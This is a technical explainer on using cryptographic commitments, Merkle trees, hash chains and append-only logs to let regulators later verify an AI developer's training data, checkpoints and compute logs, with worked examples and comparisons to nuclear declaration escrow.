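# Cryptographic commitments to AI training data, checkpoints and compute logs

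## What a commitment to a training record does

A cryptographic commitment is a short piece of data that binds its maker to a longer record without revealing that record. The company or state that trains an AI model (the developer) could give a commitment to its training record to a verifier, such as a regulator, a rival government or an international body. The developer could keep the record secret and show it to the verifier years later, and the verifier could then check that it had not changed. The record can cover the training data, copies of the model saved during training, and logs of the computer chips used.

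A commitment proves that a record has not changed since the developer committed to it, but not that the record was accurate or complete at that time.

### Hash functions

Commitments use cryptographic hash functions. A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 32 bytes whether the input is a single word or a library. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing one letter of the input gives a digest with no visible relation to the old one. The calculation needs no secret key, so anybody who has the file can repeat it.

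A good hash function is one-way, meaning nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given digest, except by guessing inputs and hashing each guess. It is also collision-resistant, meaning nobody can find two different inputs with the same digest, even though such pairs exist. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the example of 257-bit inputs to SHA-256. There are twice as many of these inputs as digests, so some must share a digest. Knowing this doesn't help anyone find a matching pair. The best general method needs about 2^128 hash calculations, which would take more than ten trillion years on a machine that did a billion billion per second. Cryptographers have no proof that SHA-256 resists cleverer attacks, but they trust it because they have tried for years to break it and failed.

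### Commit now, open later

To commit to a record m, the developer draws some secret random bytes r, known as the salt, and computes

c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The developer gives c to the verifier or publishes it. Years later comes the opening: the developer reveals r and m, and the verifier computes H(r ‖ m) and compares the result with the c it has held all along. If one bit of the record has changed, the two will not match.

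Balan and colleagues define the security of such a scheme by two properties, hiding and binding. Hiding means that the commitment reveals nothing about the record before the developer opens it. Binding means that the developer cannot open the commitment to a different record. Binding follows from collision resistance, since a second record that fitted the same c would be a collision. Hiding depends on the salt. Without it, an outsider who suspected that the developer had trained on a particular book could hash the book and look for a match, even though the hash is one-way. With the salt, the outsider would also have to guess its 32 random bytes.

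A developer with a very large record would hash its parts separately and arrange the digests in a tree or a chain, so that it can reveal one part and keep the rest secret. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed a tree for AI training, in which the developer signs the top digest and hands over pieces of the training details on request.

### Unchanged, true and complete

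A commitment lets a verifier detect changes made to a training record after the developer committed to it, but it does not show that the record was accurate or complete. Suppose a developer commits to a training record in 2026 and opens the commitment in 2036. If it has swapped an embarrassing dataset for a harmless one in the meantime, the digests will not match and the verifier will know. But if the developer wrote the harmless dataset into the record in 2026 while training on the other, every digest will match even though the record is false. The digests will also match if the record describes one training run accurately but misleads the verifier by omitting a second run that the developer carried out in another building.

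*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) acknowledges the same point for a related problem, checking how a finished model computed an answer. The operator commits to the values of all the artificial neurons in the network, but because the operator may be cheating, nothing guarantees that those values came from the real calculation. Training records have the same weakness. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) observe that faking a training history is not hard in general, because a developer could claim that its model started with the weights it actually ended with. The developer could then hash and open that false history just as it would a real one.

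A verifier must therefore test a record's content to show that it is true, for example by rerunning part of the training, and needs evidence from outside the record to show that it is complete. Shavit (2023) proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that governments track specialised chips from the factory onwards, so that a developer cannot secretly buy some and understate how many it has.

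A commitment is useful even though a liar can make a valid one, because it forces the developer to fix its account of the training early. A developer that commits in 2026 does not know which parts of the record the verifier will ask for, what tests will exist ten years later, or which employee will talk. Inventing a consistent history in 2036, once the verifier's questions are known, would be much easier. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a developer that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. Such uncertainty should deter this kind of developer. Two recent designs deliberately use this uncertainty. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientific training runs, and *OVIG* (2026), one for checking hired training providers, both pick the stretches of training to test at random, and only after the commitments to them have been made.

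A commitment works only if a dated copy of the digest is kept somewhere the developer does not control. Otherwise, the developer could alter the record, compute a new digest and present the pair as the original. *SciCheck* and *OVIG* put the copy on a shared public ledger. In one version of Shavit's plan, the chip sends the digest to a server that the verifier trusts and waits for an acknowledgement before it resumes work. If the developer loses the record, it cannot be recovered from the outside copy, which contains only the 32-byte digest.

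### What a training run leaves behind

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, its weights or parameters. Training changes them in steps. At each step the computers take a batch of data, measure how far the model's predictions are off, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model the data come as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A procedure called the optimizer decides the size of each adjustment, and it carries stored values of its own from step to step, typically running averages of earlier adjustments. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a single step as

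(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, s for the optimizer's stored values, d for the batch of data and f for the update that the code performs. A training run is this line repeated, perhaps a million times, each step starting from the result of the one before. That is why a verifier can check a record in pieces. With the state at one point, the batches that followed and the code, it can compute forward and see where it lands.

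The formula also shows what the record has to contain. It must list the data in the order of use, because the same documents in a different order produce different weights. It must also include the code and the settings, which according to Choi and colleagues include the choice of model and optimizer, the measure of error, the random seeds and possibly details of the software and hardware. Each training step replaces the weights, and developers save a copy, called a checkpoint, only from time to time. Choi and colleagues point out that saving checkpoints is already routine in large training runs, so a record built on them requires little extra work. To continue training exactly from a checkpoint, the developer must have saved the full training state, which consists of the weights, the optimizer's stored values and anything else the next step depends on.

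Shavit uses "training transcript" to mean the settings, the sequence of data and the saved weights, which together describe the calculation. A compute log records which chips ran which job, when and for how long. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain how a verifier could use such a log for "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the data centre then tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Even an accurate transcript of a single run could not show this.

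### Why wait to open it

The most obvious reason to commit to a training record instead of disclosing it is secrecy. A checkpoint contains the model, so anyone who copies it has the product. The stakes are higher between states. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare their large training runs. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want to see chip inventories, network traffic and the workload, which could reveal how fast the other state can mobilise its computing and where the bottlenecks are. The article recalls the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

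A commitment delays most of this disclosure until the secrets have probably lost much of their value, but it does not hide everything. According to War on the Rocks, even a series of summary reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. A digest published at every checkpoint would do the same, because it would reveal the timing of the checkpoints, though not their contents.

The other reason is that inspectors do not currently have access. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News) reports that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI, but it also quotes President Trump as saying "I'm not looking to open it up." *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government explained how the leaders' November agreement would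 work. Access is also limited within each country. The China analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that current rules give independent evaluators no continuing role during development. He said such a role is only a proposal in the United States.

There is demand for something in between. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues from the Chinese side that the developer need not be the only holder of tamper-evident records of what a model did. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives the example of checking that training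 follows agreed code and data without revealing the weights or the data themselves. Amodo builds such systems, so it has an interest in their adoption. The most direct proposal is in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft whose sample rules would require developers to commit all checkpoints, and the training data between them, to at least one independent body without revealing them.

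Committing early also allows a training record to be checked later with methods that are not ready yet. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed still needed years of research. A developer that keeps its files but does not commit to them now will have no way of showing, once those methods are ready, that it did not write the files shortly beforehand. The cryptography does not compel anyone to open a commitment. A developer will do so only if a law or treaty requires it, or if it wants to be believed.

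### An invented training run

The quantities are easier to follow with one example. The run below is invented, with round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Quantity | Invented run |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion |
| Training data | 20 trillion tokens |
| Data per step | 20 million tokens |
| Steps | 1 million |
| Total computation | about 1.2 × 10^26 operations |
| Chips | 50,000 |
| Effective speed of each chip | 4 × 10^14 operations a second |
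| Duration | about 69 days |

The total comes from a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26. The 50,000 chips together perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run takes six million seconds, or six seconds a step. Shavit projected nearly the same total, 1.27 × 10^26, for a future model with a trillion parameters.

For a real comparison, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, says that the larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. Only 49 billion of the parameters are active for any one token, and the rule of thumb counts only those, so it puts the training computation at a little under 10^25 operations. The invented run needs twelve or thirteen times as much because it uses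 every parameter on every token. V4-Pro's checkpoints take more storage, however, because a checkpoint has to hold all the parameters, active or not, and V4-Pro has 60 per cent more of them than the invented model.

The number of steps depends heavily on the batch size. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers raised the batch to 134 million tokens during training. If the invented run used that batch size throughout, it would take about 150,000 steps instead of a million, with correspondingly fewer states to record. All these runs are far larger than any on which Liu and Sharma tested their step-by-step records. Their biggest test model had about 2 billion parameters, a five-hundredth as many as the invented one.

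## Building the commitment from hashes, trees and chains

The simplest commitment is an unsalted digest, H(m). It is binding, and it hides any record that nobody could guess, such as the weights of a large model. But much of a training record is easy to guess. If a developer publishes the SHA-256 digest of "chips in use: 50000", a rival who knows the format can hash that line with every number from 1 to a million and look for a match. This takes a laptop about a second.

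*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, a 2019 design for nuclear declarations by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, states that a digest conceals a value only if the value comes from a random distribution with high entropy, meaning that there are too many plausible values to try. The chip count does not meet this condition, and neither do dates, names of well-known datasets or yes-or-no answers.

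### Adding a salt

In c = H(r ‖ m), the salt r supplies the entropy that m lacks. It consists of 32 random bytes, so it has 2^256 possible values, far too many for the rival to try.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal definitions of binding and hiding. Both limit the probability that an attacker with bounded computing power succeeds.

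For binding, the attacker is the developer itself. It succeeds if it can produce two different records m and m′, with salts r and r′, that fit the same commitment. The scheme is binding if, for every such attacker,

Pr[ H(r ‖ m) = H(r′ ‖ m′) and m ≠ m′ ] is negligible.

A probability is technically "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the salts and digests get longer. SHA-256 digests have a fixed length, so in practice the term means that nobody can find such a pair with a realistic amount of computing power.

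The salt must have a fixed length. Otherwise, the developer could hash the string "9150000" and later say either that the salt was "9" and the number of chips 150,000, or that the salt was "91" and the number 50,000. Both openings give the same digest, so the developer could change the number without finding a collision.

For hiding, the attacker is anyone who sees the commitment. The attacker chooses two records, m₀ and m₁. A referee secretly tosses a coin to pick b = 0 or b = 1, draws a fresh salt and hands over H(r ‖ m_b). The attacker then makes a guess b′ at which record is inside. The scheme is hiding if

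| Pr[ b′ = b ] − 1/2 | is negligible,

in other words, if the attacker does no better than a coin toss. This is a demanding test, because the attacker wrote both records and knows everything about them. A bare digest fails it at once, since the attacker hashes m₀ and m₁ and sees which one matches. With a 32-byte salt, an attacker that tried 2^100 salts, far more than any computer could, would hit the right one with a probability of about 2^−156.

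Hiding needs a slightly stronger assumption about the hash function than binding does. A function could be collision-resistant and one-way and still leak a few bits of its input, so cryptographers routinely treat the output of SHA-256 as if it were random. Pedersen commitments, which use algebra in place of a hash function, hide the record without this assumption.

The developer and the verifier must also agree on the exact bytes to hash. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes commitments for the trade in training data. Its scheme writes a model's weights as text in a fixed order, rounded to eight decimal places, before hashing them with the salt. The rounding prevents tiny differences in computer arithmetic from changing the digest, but the commitment can't distinguish two models that differ only beyond the eighth decimal place.

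### A tree over eight items

A single salted digest has to be opened all at once. If the developer hashed 20 trillion tokens together, it would have to hand over all of them to prove that one document was among them. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this problem.

Suppose a developer has eight items, d₀ to d₇, such as files of training data, and gives each its own salt, r₀ to r₇. The developer hashes each item with its salt to make a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one digest is left. Each hash input starts with a one-byte prefix, 0x00 for a leaf and 0x01 for everything above it.

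```
L0 = H(0x00 ‖ r0 ‖ d0), and likewise L1 to L7

A = H(0x01 ‖ L0 ‖ L1)      B = H(0x01 ‖ L2 ‖ L3)
C = H(0x01 ‖ L4 ‖ L5)      D = H(0x01 ‖ L6 ‖ L7)
E = H(0x01 ‖ A ‖ B)        F = H(0x01 ‖ C ‖ D)
R = H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ F)

                 R
            /         \
         E               F
       /   \           /   \
     A       B       C       D
    / \     / \     / \     / \
  L0  L1  L2  L3  L4  L5  L6  L7
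```

The developer gives the verifier R, the root. Years later the verifier asks for item 5. The developer hands over d₅, its salt r₅ and three digests, L4, D and E, which form the inclusion proof. The verifier then computes

1. L5 = H(0x00 ‖ r₅ ‖ d₅)
2. C = H(0x01 ‖ L4 ‖ L5)
3. F = H(0x01 ‖ C ‖ D)
4. R = H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ F)

and compares the last result with the root it has held since the start. If the developer had substituted another file for d₅, L5 would come out different, and to arrive at the same root the developer would need a collision somewhere along the path.

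The verifier also uses the item's position to work out which digest goes on the left at each step. Position 5 is 101 in binary, so the route down from the root is right, left, right. The proof therefore shows both that the item was in the list and where it was. This matters for training data because the order of the data affects the weights.

A proof for a tree with n leaves contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ digests (log₂ n rounded up) of 32 bytes each. For eight leaves, that is 96 bytes. If the developer in the invented run made one leaf for each of its million training steps, a proof would take up to 20 digests, or 640 bytes. With a billion leaves, it would take up to 960 bytes. Building a tree takes n hashes for the leaves and n − 1 for the other nodes. All the digests in the million-leaf tree would fit in about 64 megabytes.

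### Why leaves and inner nodes need different prefixes

Without the prefixes, C would be H(L4 ‖ L5) and would be indistinguishable from a leaf. A leaf whose salt is L4 and whose data is the 32-byte string L5 would have the same 64-byte input.

A dishonest developer could exploit this. Before committing, it hashes two datasets that it might want to hide and puts the hash of the pair of digests into the tree. If a verifier later asks about that position, the developer can claim that the item was a short corrupted file, or it can reveal the two datasets as leaves one level further down. The digests match either way. Because the developer can open the same root in two different ways, the commitment is not binding, even though the hash function is sound.

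With prefixes, a leaf's input starts with 0x00 and an inner node's with 0x01, so the two inputs can never be the same. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies a system of public logs for website certificates. It requires this separation to provide second-preimage resistance, which means that nobody can find a second input with the same digest as a given one.

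Lists whose length is not a power of two need care for the same reason. The tree that Xu and colleagues describe has no prefixes, and when a level has an odd number of nodes, it repeats the last one to complete the pair. The list a, b, c therefore has the same root as a, b, c, c, so a developer could later argue about whether it had used c once or twice. Laurie and colleagues avoid the repetition by splitting a list of n items at the largest power of two below n, so seven items become four and three, and a leftover item joins the tree higher up. The number of leaves then determines the tree's shape.

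### Why every leaf needs its own salt

Every inclusion proof reveals some digests of other items. In the example above, the verifier received L4 to check item 5. If L4 were an unsalted digest of d₄, the verifier could test guesses at d₄ just as the rival did with the chip count. Xu and colleagues' tree has this weakness because its leaves are unsalted digests of the documents.

A single salt shared by the whole tree would not fix the problem, because the developer has to reveal it when it opens the first item. From then on, the verifier can test guesses at every neighbour whose digest it sees. It could even test guesses against D, which covers two items, by guessing both together. If each leaf has its own salt, opening one item does not help the verifier guess the others.

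A million salts take up 32 megabytes and a billion take up 32 gigabytes. The storage is cheap, but the developer has to keep all of them secret and intact for years, and if it loses a salt it can never open that leaf. It can avoid keeping them by deriving every salt from one secret key K:

rᵢ = HMAC(K, i)

HMAC is a standard way of hashing a message together with a secret key, here K, and i is the position of the leaf. To anyone without K, the results look like independent random numbers, so a verifier that has seen r₅ learns nothing about r₄ or K. The developer should also include the name of the training run in the input, or two trees made with the same key would share their salts.

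The developer can also derive keys down the tree, using K to make a key for each half, then using those to make keys for the quarters, and so on down to the leaves. It can then open a whole block of items, such as everything from one month, by handing over the data and a single key, while the salts outside the block stay secret.

The drawback is that every salt now depends on K. If K leaks, anyone who holds the leaf digests can test guesses at all the items. If the developer loses K, it loses every salt and may be unable to prove anything later. Neither accident affects binding, because the developer can't open a leaf to a second record however badly it chose or guarded its salts.

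### Hash chains

A Merkle tree suits a finished list. A compute log grows every hour, and a developer may want to commit to each entry as it arrives. A hash chain does this by including the previous digest in every new one. In the version below, cᵢ is the salted digest of log entry i:

```
h1 = H(c1)
h2 = H(h1 ‖ c2)
h3 = H(h2 ‖ c3)
h4 = H(h3 ‖ c4)
h5 = H(h4 ‖ c5)
h6 = H(h5 ‖ c6)
```

The latest digest, h6, commits to all six entries and their order. If the developer changes entry 3 from 40,000 chips running overnight to 4,000, c3 changes. That changes h3, and in turn h4, h5 and h6, but leaves h1 and h2 the same. A verifier that holds the original h6 will see that it does not match the edited log.

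If the verifier received a digest every evening, it can also narrow down where the edit is. For example, suppose it holds h2 from Monday, h4 from Tuesday and h6 from Wednesday. If the edited log reproduces h2 but not h4, the first change must be in entry 3 or 4. A verifier that held none of these digests would not detect the edit.

Xu and colleagues build what they call a training ledger as a chain. It starts from a commitment to the model's initial weights, and each entry records the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, the model's test scores and a commitment to the new weights. The ledger's root for the dataset covers the documents' identifiers, not their text, so it fixes the text only if each identifier depends on that text, for example because it is a digest.

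A chain is inefficient for checking a single entry. To prove that entry 3 lies under h6, the developer must supply the entry with its salt, h2, and then c4, c5 and c6, and the verifier must recompute every link from there to the end. With a million entries, this takes half a million digests on average, or 16 megabytes, compared with 640 bytes for a tree. That is manageable for one check, but not for thousands of checks on a log with billions of entries. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, reported that a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million, while the tree in their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes.

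An earlier design added links that jump over many entries at a time. According to Crosby and Wallach, an auditor with no earlier contact with the log still has to receive every event, because the long links might be inconsistent with the short ones.

### A tree that can grow

An alternative is to build a tree and compute a new root whenever entries arrive. But a verifier that received one root on Monday and another on Friday can't tell from the roots alone whether Friday's tree still contains Monday's entries unchanged.

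Crosby and Wallach solved this with a "history tree", in which a short proof connects any two roots. Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same tree, but treats trees that are not full slightly differently. Its logs hold website certificates, files in which a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to a particular site. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) traces the system back to the 2011 hacking of DigiNotar, one of these authorities. A log can't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but a website's owner can search the log for certificates they never requested. Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of digital data. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest using Merkle trees so that a developer can later prove whether an item was in its training data.

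The proof that connects two roots is called a consistency proof. Suppose the log held six entries on Monday and eight on Friday. In the letters of the tree above, E covers the first four entries and C covers the next two, so Monday's root was

R₆ = H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ C)

and Friday's is

R₈ = H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ F), where F = H(0x01 ‖ C ‖ D).

The developer sends three digests, C, D and E, and the verifier

1. computes H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ C) and checks that it equals the root it received on Monday
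2. computes F = H(0x01 ‖ C ‖ D)
3. computes H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ F) and checks that it equals Friday's root.

E and C together cover all six of Monday's entries, and the verifier used the same E and C to compute both roots. So the verifier knows, without seeing any entries, that Friday's log begins with Monday's six entries, unchanged and in the same order. If the developer had edited entry 2 during the week, E would have changed, and the developer could not have found a single value of E that produced both roots.

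Some earlier log sizes need a longer proof. If Monday's log had held only three entries, its root would have been H(0x01 ‖ A ‖ L2), and the node B, which covers the third and fourth entries, would not yet have existed. The developer would then have to send L2 and L3 separately, along with A and F, four digests in all. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit of ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 digests, where n is the number of entries in the later log. For a million entries, that is 21 digests, or 672 bytes.

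Crosby and Wallach point out that after a successful check the verifier can discard the older root, because the newer one commits to the same history. A verifier of training records should probably keep Monday's root anyway, because it is the verifier's evidence that the six entries existed on Monday and takes only 32 bytes to store.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other machines handled the digital signatures. If each of the 50,000 chips in the invented run reported once a minute, the log would receive about 830 entries a second. Once a part of the tree is full, its digest never changes, so the developer can keep the tree on write-once storage. Crosby and Wallach also show how to store totals in the nodes, which could help add up chip-hours.

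Engineers are still developing this kind of log for the web. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a new type of certificate with public logging built in. One reason for the design is the large size of signatures that can withstand quantum computers.

The log works only if somebody checks it. Crosby and Wallach warn that if a developer knows nobody will ever ask for a proof involving a certain root, it is free to tamper with the entries under that root. An inclusion proof is short, but it only confirms an entry that the verifier already knows about. The verifier needs the whole log to search for entries it doesn't know about. In a comparison of logs of this type, Google expects a small number of dedicated auditors to download the entire dataset for such searches.

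A developer could also keep two logs, showing one to the American regulator and the other to the Chinese one, with valid consistency proofs for each. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can do this, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party until better mechanisms exist. Crosby and Wallach propose that recipients compare the roots they receive, or that the log publish each root so that everyone sees the same one. For training records, the comparison is easy if the two regulators are willing to talk to each other, since they only have to exchange 32 bytes.

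### Opening a declaration site by site

Philippe and colleagues designed their escrow for talks between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start. North Korea had good reason to refuse, because the list would show its opponent which targets to strike if the talks collapsed. Under the escrow, North Korea would write the complete list, hand over only the root of a Merkle tree, and then open the list one site at a time as the talks progressed.

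Philippe and colleagues give each point of a grid over North Korea its own leaf in the tree. The grid has a spacing of one minute of latitude and longitude, roughly a mile, which gives 151,200 points. Nine binary digits for a point's row and nine for its column specify an 18-step path from the root to its leaf. North Korea would probably have only 100 to 200 sites to declare, and each remaining leaf commits to the statement that there is nothing at that point. An inclusion proof takes 18 digests, or 576 bytes.

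Filling the tree with empty leaves has two advantages. It hides the number of sites from the verifier, who could estimate it from the length of a proof if the tree held only real sites. It also lets North Korea open an empty leaf to prove that it declared nothing at that point. Both advantages depend on the random number in each leaf. Without it, anyone could compute the hash of an empty leaf and identify which leaves contain sites.

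Each site can itself be opened in stages. The outer message contains the facility's type, coordinates and status, and the digest of an inner message that lists the warheads, the missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could reveal that a storage site exists and wait until just before an inspection to reveal its contents. The inner message needs its own random number because a warhead count is as easy to guess as a chip count.

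The outer message contains a second random number, which the inspectors supply. North Korea could not have known this number in advance, so it must have made the commitment after the inspectors generated the number and no later than the day it handed over the root. An AI developer could use the same method to show that it did not prepare its commitment long before the training it describes.

Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to find out whether the declaration is complete. Suppose American intelligence suspects a site that North Korea has not yet revealed. The United States names the coordinates, and North Korea must open the leaf for that location. If the leaf lists the site, the two sides schedule an inspection for later. If the leaf is empty, North Korea must admit inspectors to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. Because North Korea can't know which sites the United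 States has discovered, it has an incentive to declare everything at the start. The method depends on good intelligence, since a site that nobody suspects would stay hidden.

The order of opening also matters. North Korea would probably prefer to begin with sites that are already known, while the United States would learn more from sites picked at random. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests a neutral way to choose in a related case, where a state wants to show that some of its missile silos are empty. A public random number generator selects the silos from a cryptographically protected declaration, and satellites observe them.

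The escrow developed from a proposal in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017). *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to reveal even less. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. A state could use these proofs to prove that it was complying with a treaty while keeping its warhead records secret.

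Philippe and colleagues add a chain for declarations that a state repeats, say every year. The state signs each new commitment together with the digest of the previous signed one, so it can't later disown or replace an old declaration. With one link a year, following the chain takes little computation.

A developer could build one tree for the data, one for the checkpoints and one for the compute log, then hash the three roots, each with its own salt, into a single digest. It might open the compute log after two years to show how large the run was, and keep the data closed for ten. If a record has a known list of slots, its tree could have a fixed leaf for each one. For example, if the compute log had a leaf for every chip on every day, the developer could open one leaf to prove that it had declared that chip idle that day, and an inspector could compare the declaration with other evidence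 about the chip.

The table compares the constructions. The sizes assume 32-byte digests and, unless otherwise stated, a record of one million items. They exclude the opened data and salts.

| Construction | What can be opened separately | Proof size | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare digest | Nothing; the whole record at once | None | Hide data that someone can guess |
| Salted digest | Nothing; the whole record at once | None | Prove one item while the rest stays secret |
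| Merkle tree with salted leaves | Any item | 32 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ bytes (640 bytes) | Link two successive roots without a consistency proof |
| Hash chain | Any entry, if the verifier walks to the end of the chain | Up to 32 × n bytes (16 MB on average) | Prove an early entry cheaply |
| Append-only Merkle log | Any entry, and the fact that a later log extends an earlier one | 640 bytes for inclusion, up to 672 for consistency | Stop a developer from showing different logs to different verifiers |
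| Map-based escrow | Any point on the map, including an empty one, and one level of detail at a time | 576 bytes for the North Korean grid | Reveal a site that the state left out and nobody suspects |

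## Committing the training data

Training data passes through several forms before it reaches the model. The developer collects web pages, books and computer code. It then strips out menus and advertisements, drops duplicates, and discards pages that its filters rate as poor or dangerous. Finally, a program called a tokeniser turns the remaining text into numbers, one per token, and the developer packs these into sequences of equal length. In the invented run, each sequence has 8,000 tokens. The developer can commit to the data at any of these stages, and its choice determines which questions it can answer later.

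### Documents, filtered text or tokens

A commitment to the raw documents helps answer questions about sources, such as whether the developer copied a newspaper's archive, when it downloaded a page and what licence the page carried. It also lets a verifier check the filters. If a developer claims that it filtered out instructions for making nerve agents, the verifier can ask to see some of the discarded pages. But the raw documents don't show what the model learned from, because the developer may have discarded most of them before training.

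Filtered text is the easiest form to read and search. It shows which content passed the filters, but not how often the developer used each document or in what order.

The token sequences are the data dᵢ in the formula for a training step, so a verifier needs them to rerun any part of the training. They also show how many tokens the model processed, which the verifier needs to estimate the total computation. But by this stage the developer has usually dropped the web addresses, dates and licences. A sequence may also start in the middle of one page and end in the middle of another, and the verifier needs the tokeniser to turn the numbers back into words.

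A developer should commit to the source documents, the final token sequences, and the code that turns one into the other. The commitment must also cover the tokeniser's vocabulary, the filter settings, any random seeds, and the weights of any model used as a filter. Committing to the filtered text is optional, since the code can regenerate it, but a saved copy is useful if the code no longer runs in ten years.

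A developer that committed only to the sequences could not show that a passage came from a licensed copy, and one that committed only to the documents could claim that a filter had removed any that later proved embarrassing. If the developer commits to both, the verifier can pick a document, run the code on it, and check that it either produces tokens in the committed sequences or fails the filter. The verifier can also pick a sequence and ask for the documents behind it, which would expose text that has no committed source. The developer needs an index of the documents in each sequence to answer such requests. Duplicates are harder to check because whether the code drops a page depends on the rest of the collection, so the developer also has to open the copy that it kept.

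These are spot checks, so they do not prove that the two commitments describe the same data throughout. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, has a similar problem with much smaller models. Its protocol makes two kinds of commitment to one set of training data, but the cryptography does not force them to match. Sharma ranks this gap as the highest priority for future work.

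### How much data to put under one leaf

The developer must next decide how much data each leaf of the Merkle tree covers. Meiklejohn and colleagues let a leaf cover anything from a single data point to a whole dataset.

In the invented run, 20 trillion tokens make 2.5 billion sequences of 8,000 tokens, which take up 80 terabytes (TB) at four bytes a token. One 32-byte digest per sequence adds 80 gigabytes (GB), a thousandth of the data's size. The base-2 logarithm of 2.5 billion is about 31.2, so an inclusion proof needs up to 32 digests, or 1,024 bytes. The table compares these figures with those for other leaf sizes, assuming that the average document has 1,000 tokens.

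| One leaf covers | Number of leaves | Leaf digests | Inclusion proof | Data revealed by opening one leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 1 | 32 bytes | None | 80 TB |
| A file of 1 GB | 80,000 | 2.6 MB | 544 bytes | 1 GB |
| A sequence | 2.5 billion | 80 GB | 1,024 bytes | 32 KB |
| A document | 20 billion | 640 GB | 1,120 bytes | 4 KB |

Large leaves save very little and force the developer to reveal far more than the verifier asked for. To show one page from a 1 GB file, the developer would have to hand over about 250,000 documents. At the other extreme, one leaf per token would need 640 TB of digests, eight times the size of the data.

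The best arrangement is probably one leaf per document in the tree of sources and one leaf per sequence in the tree of training data, because authors and publishers ask about documents, while the training code reads sequences. Each step of the hypothetical run uses 2,500 sequences, so a verifier would need 80 megabytes of tokens and about 2.5 megabytes of proofs to rerun a step.

### Deriving the order from the data

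A dated commitment to a dataset does not prove that the model was trained on it. A developer that trained on something else could later invent a training history that leads from the committed data to the real weights. Choi and colleagues describe two known ways of doing this. The developer can choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the final ones, or it can craft or reorder the data so that each update moves the weights in a chosen direction.

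Their defence is to take both choices away from the developer. It must compute a random seed from the dataset itself:

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ s_rand )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the data items in some initial order, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Two public generators then expand the seed:

W₀ = G_r(s)  and  S = G_p(s)

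W₀ is the full set of starting weights, and S is the shuffled order in which the developer must use the data. The developer leaves the last items in this order out of training, and the verifier can use them later for comparison.

Suppose a developer has a finished model and wants to invent a dataset for it. To craft an item that moves the weights in the right direction at step 500,000, the developer has to know the weights at that step. Those weights depend on the starting weights and all the earlier batches, which depend on the seed, which depends on every item in the dataset, including the one the developer has not written yet. Writing the item changes the seed, so the run starts from different weights and the item moves to a random place in a new order.

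If the developer replaces one embarrassing document in a genuine record, or changes even one bit of that document, the verifier will compute a different seed from the altered data. The starting weights and data order derived from that seed won't match the saved checkpoints.
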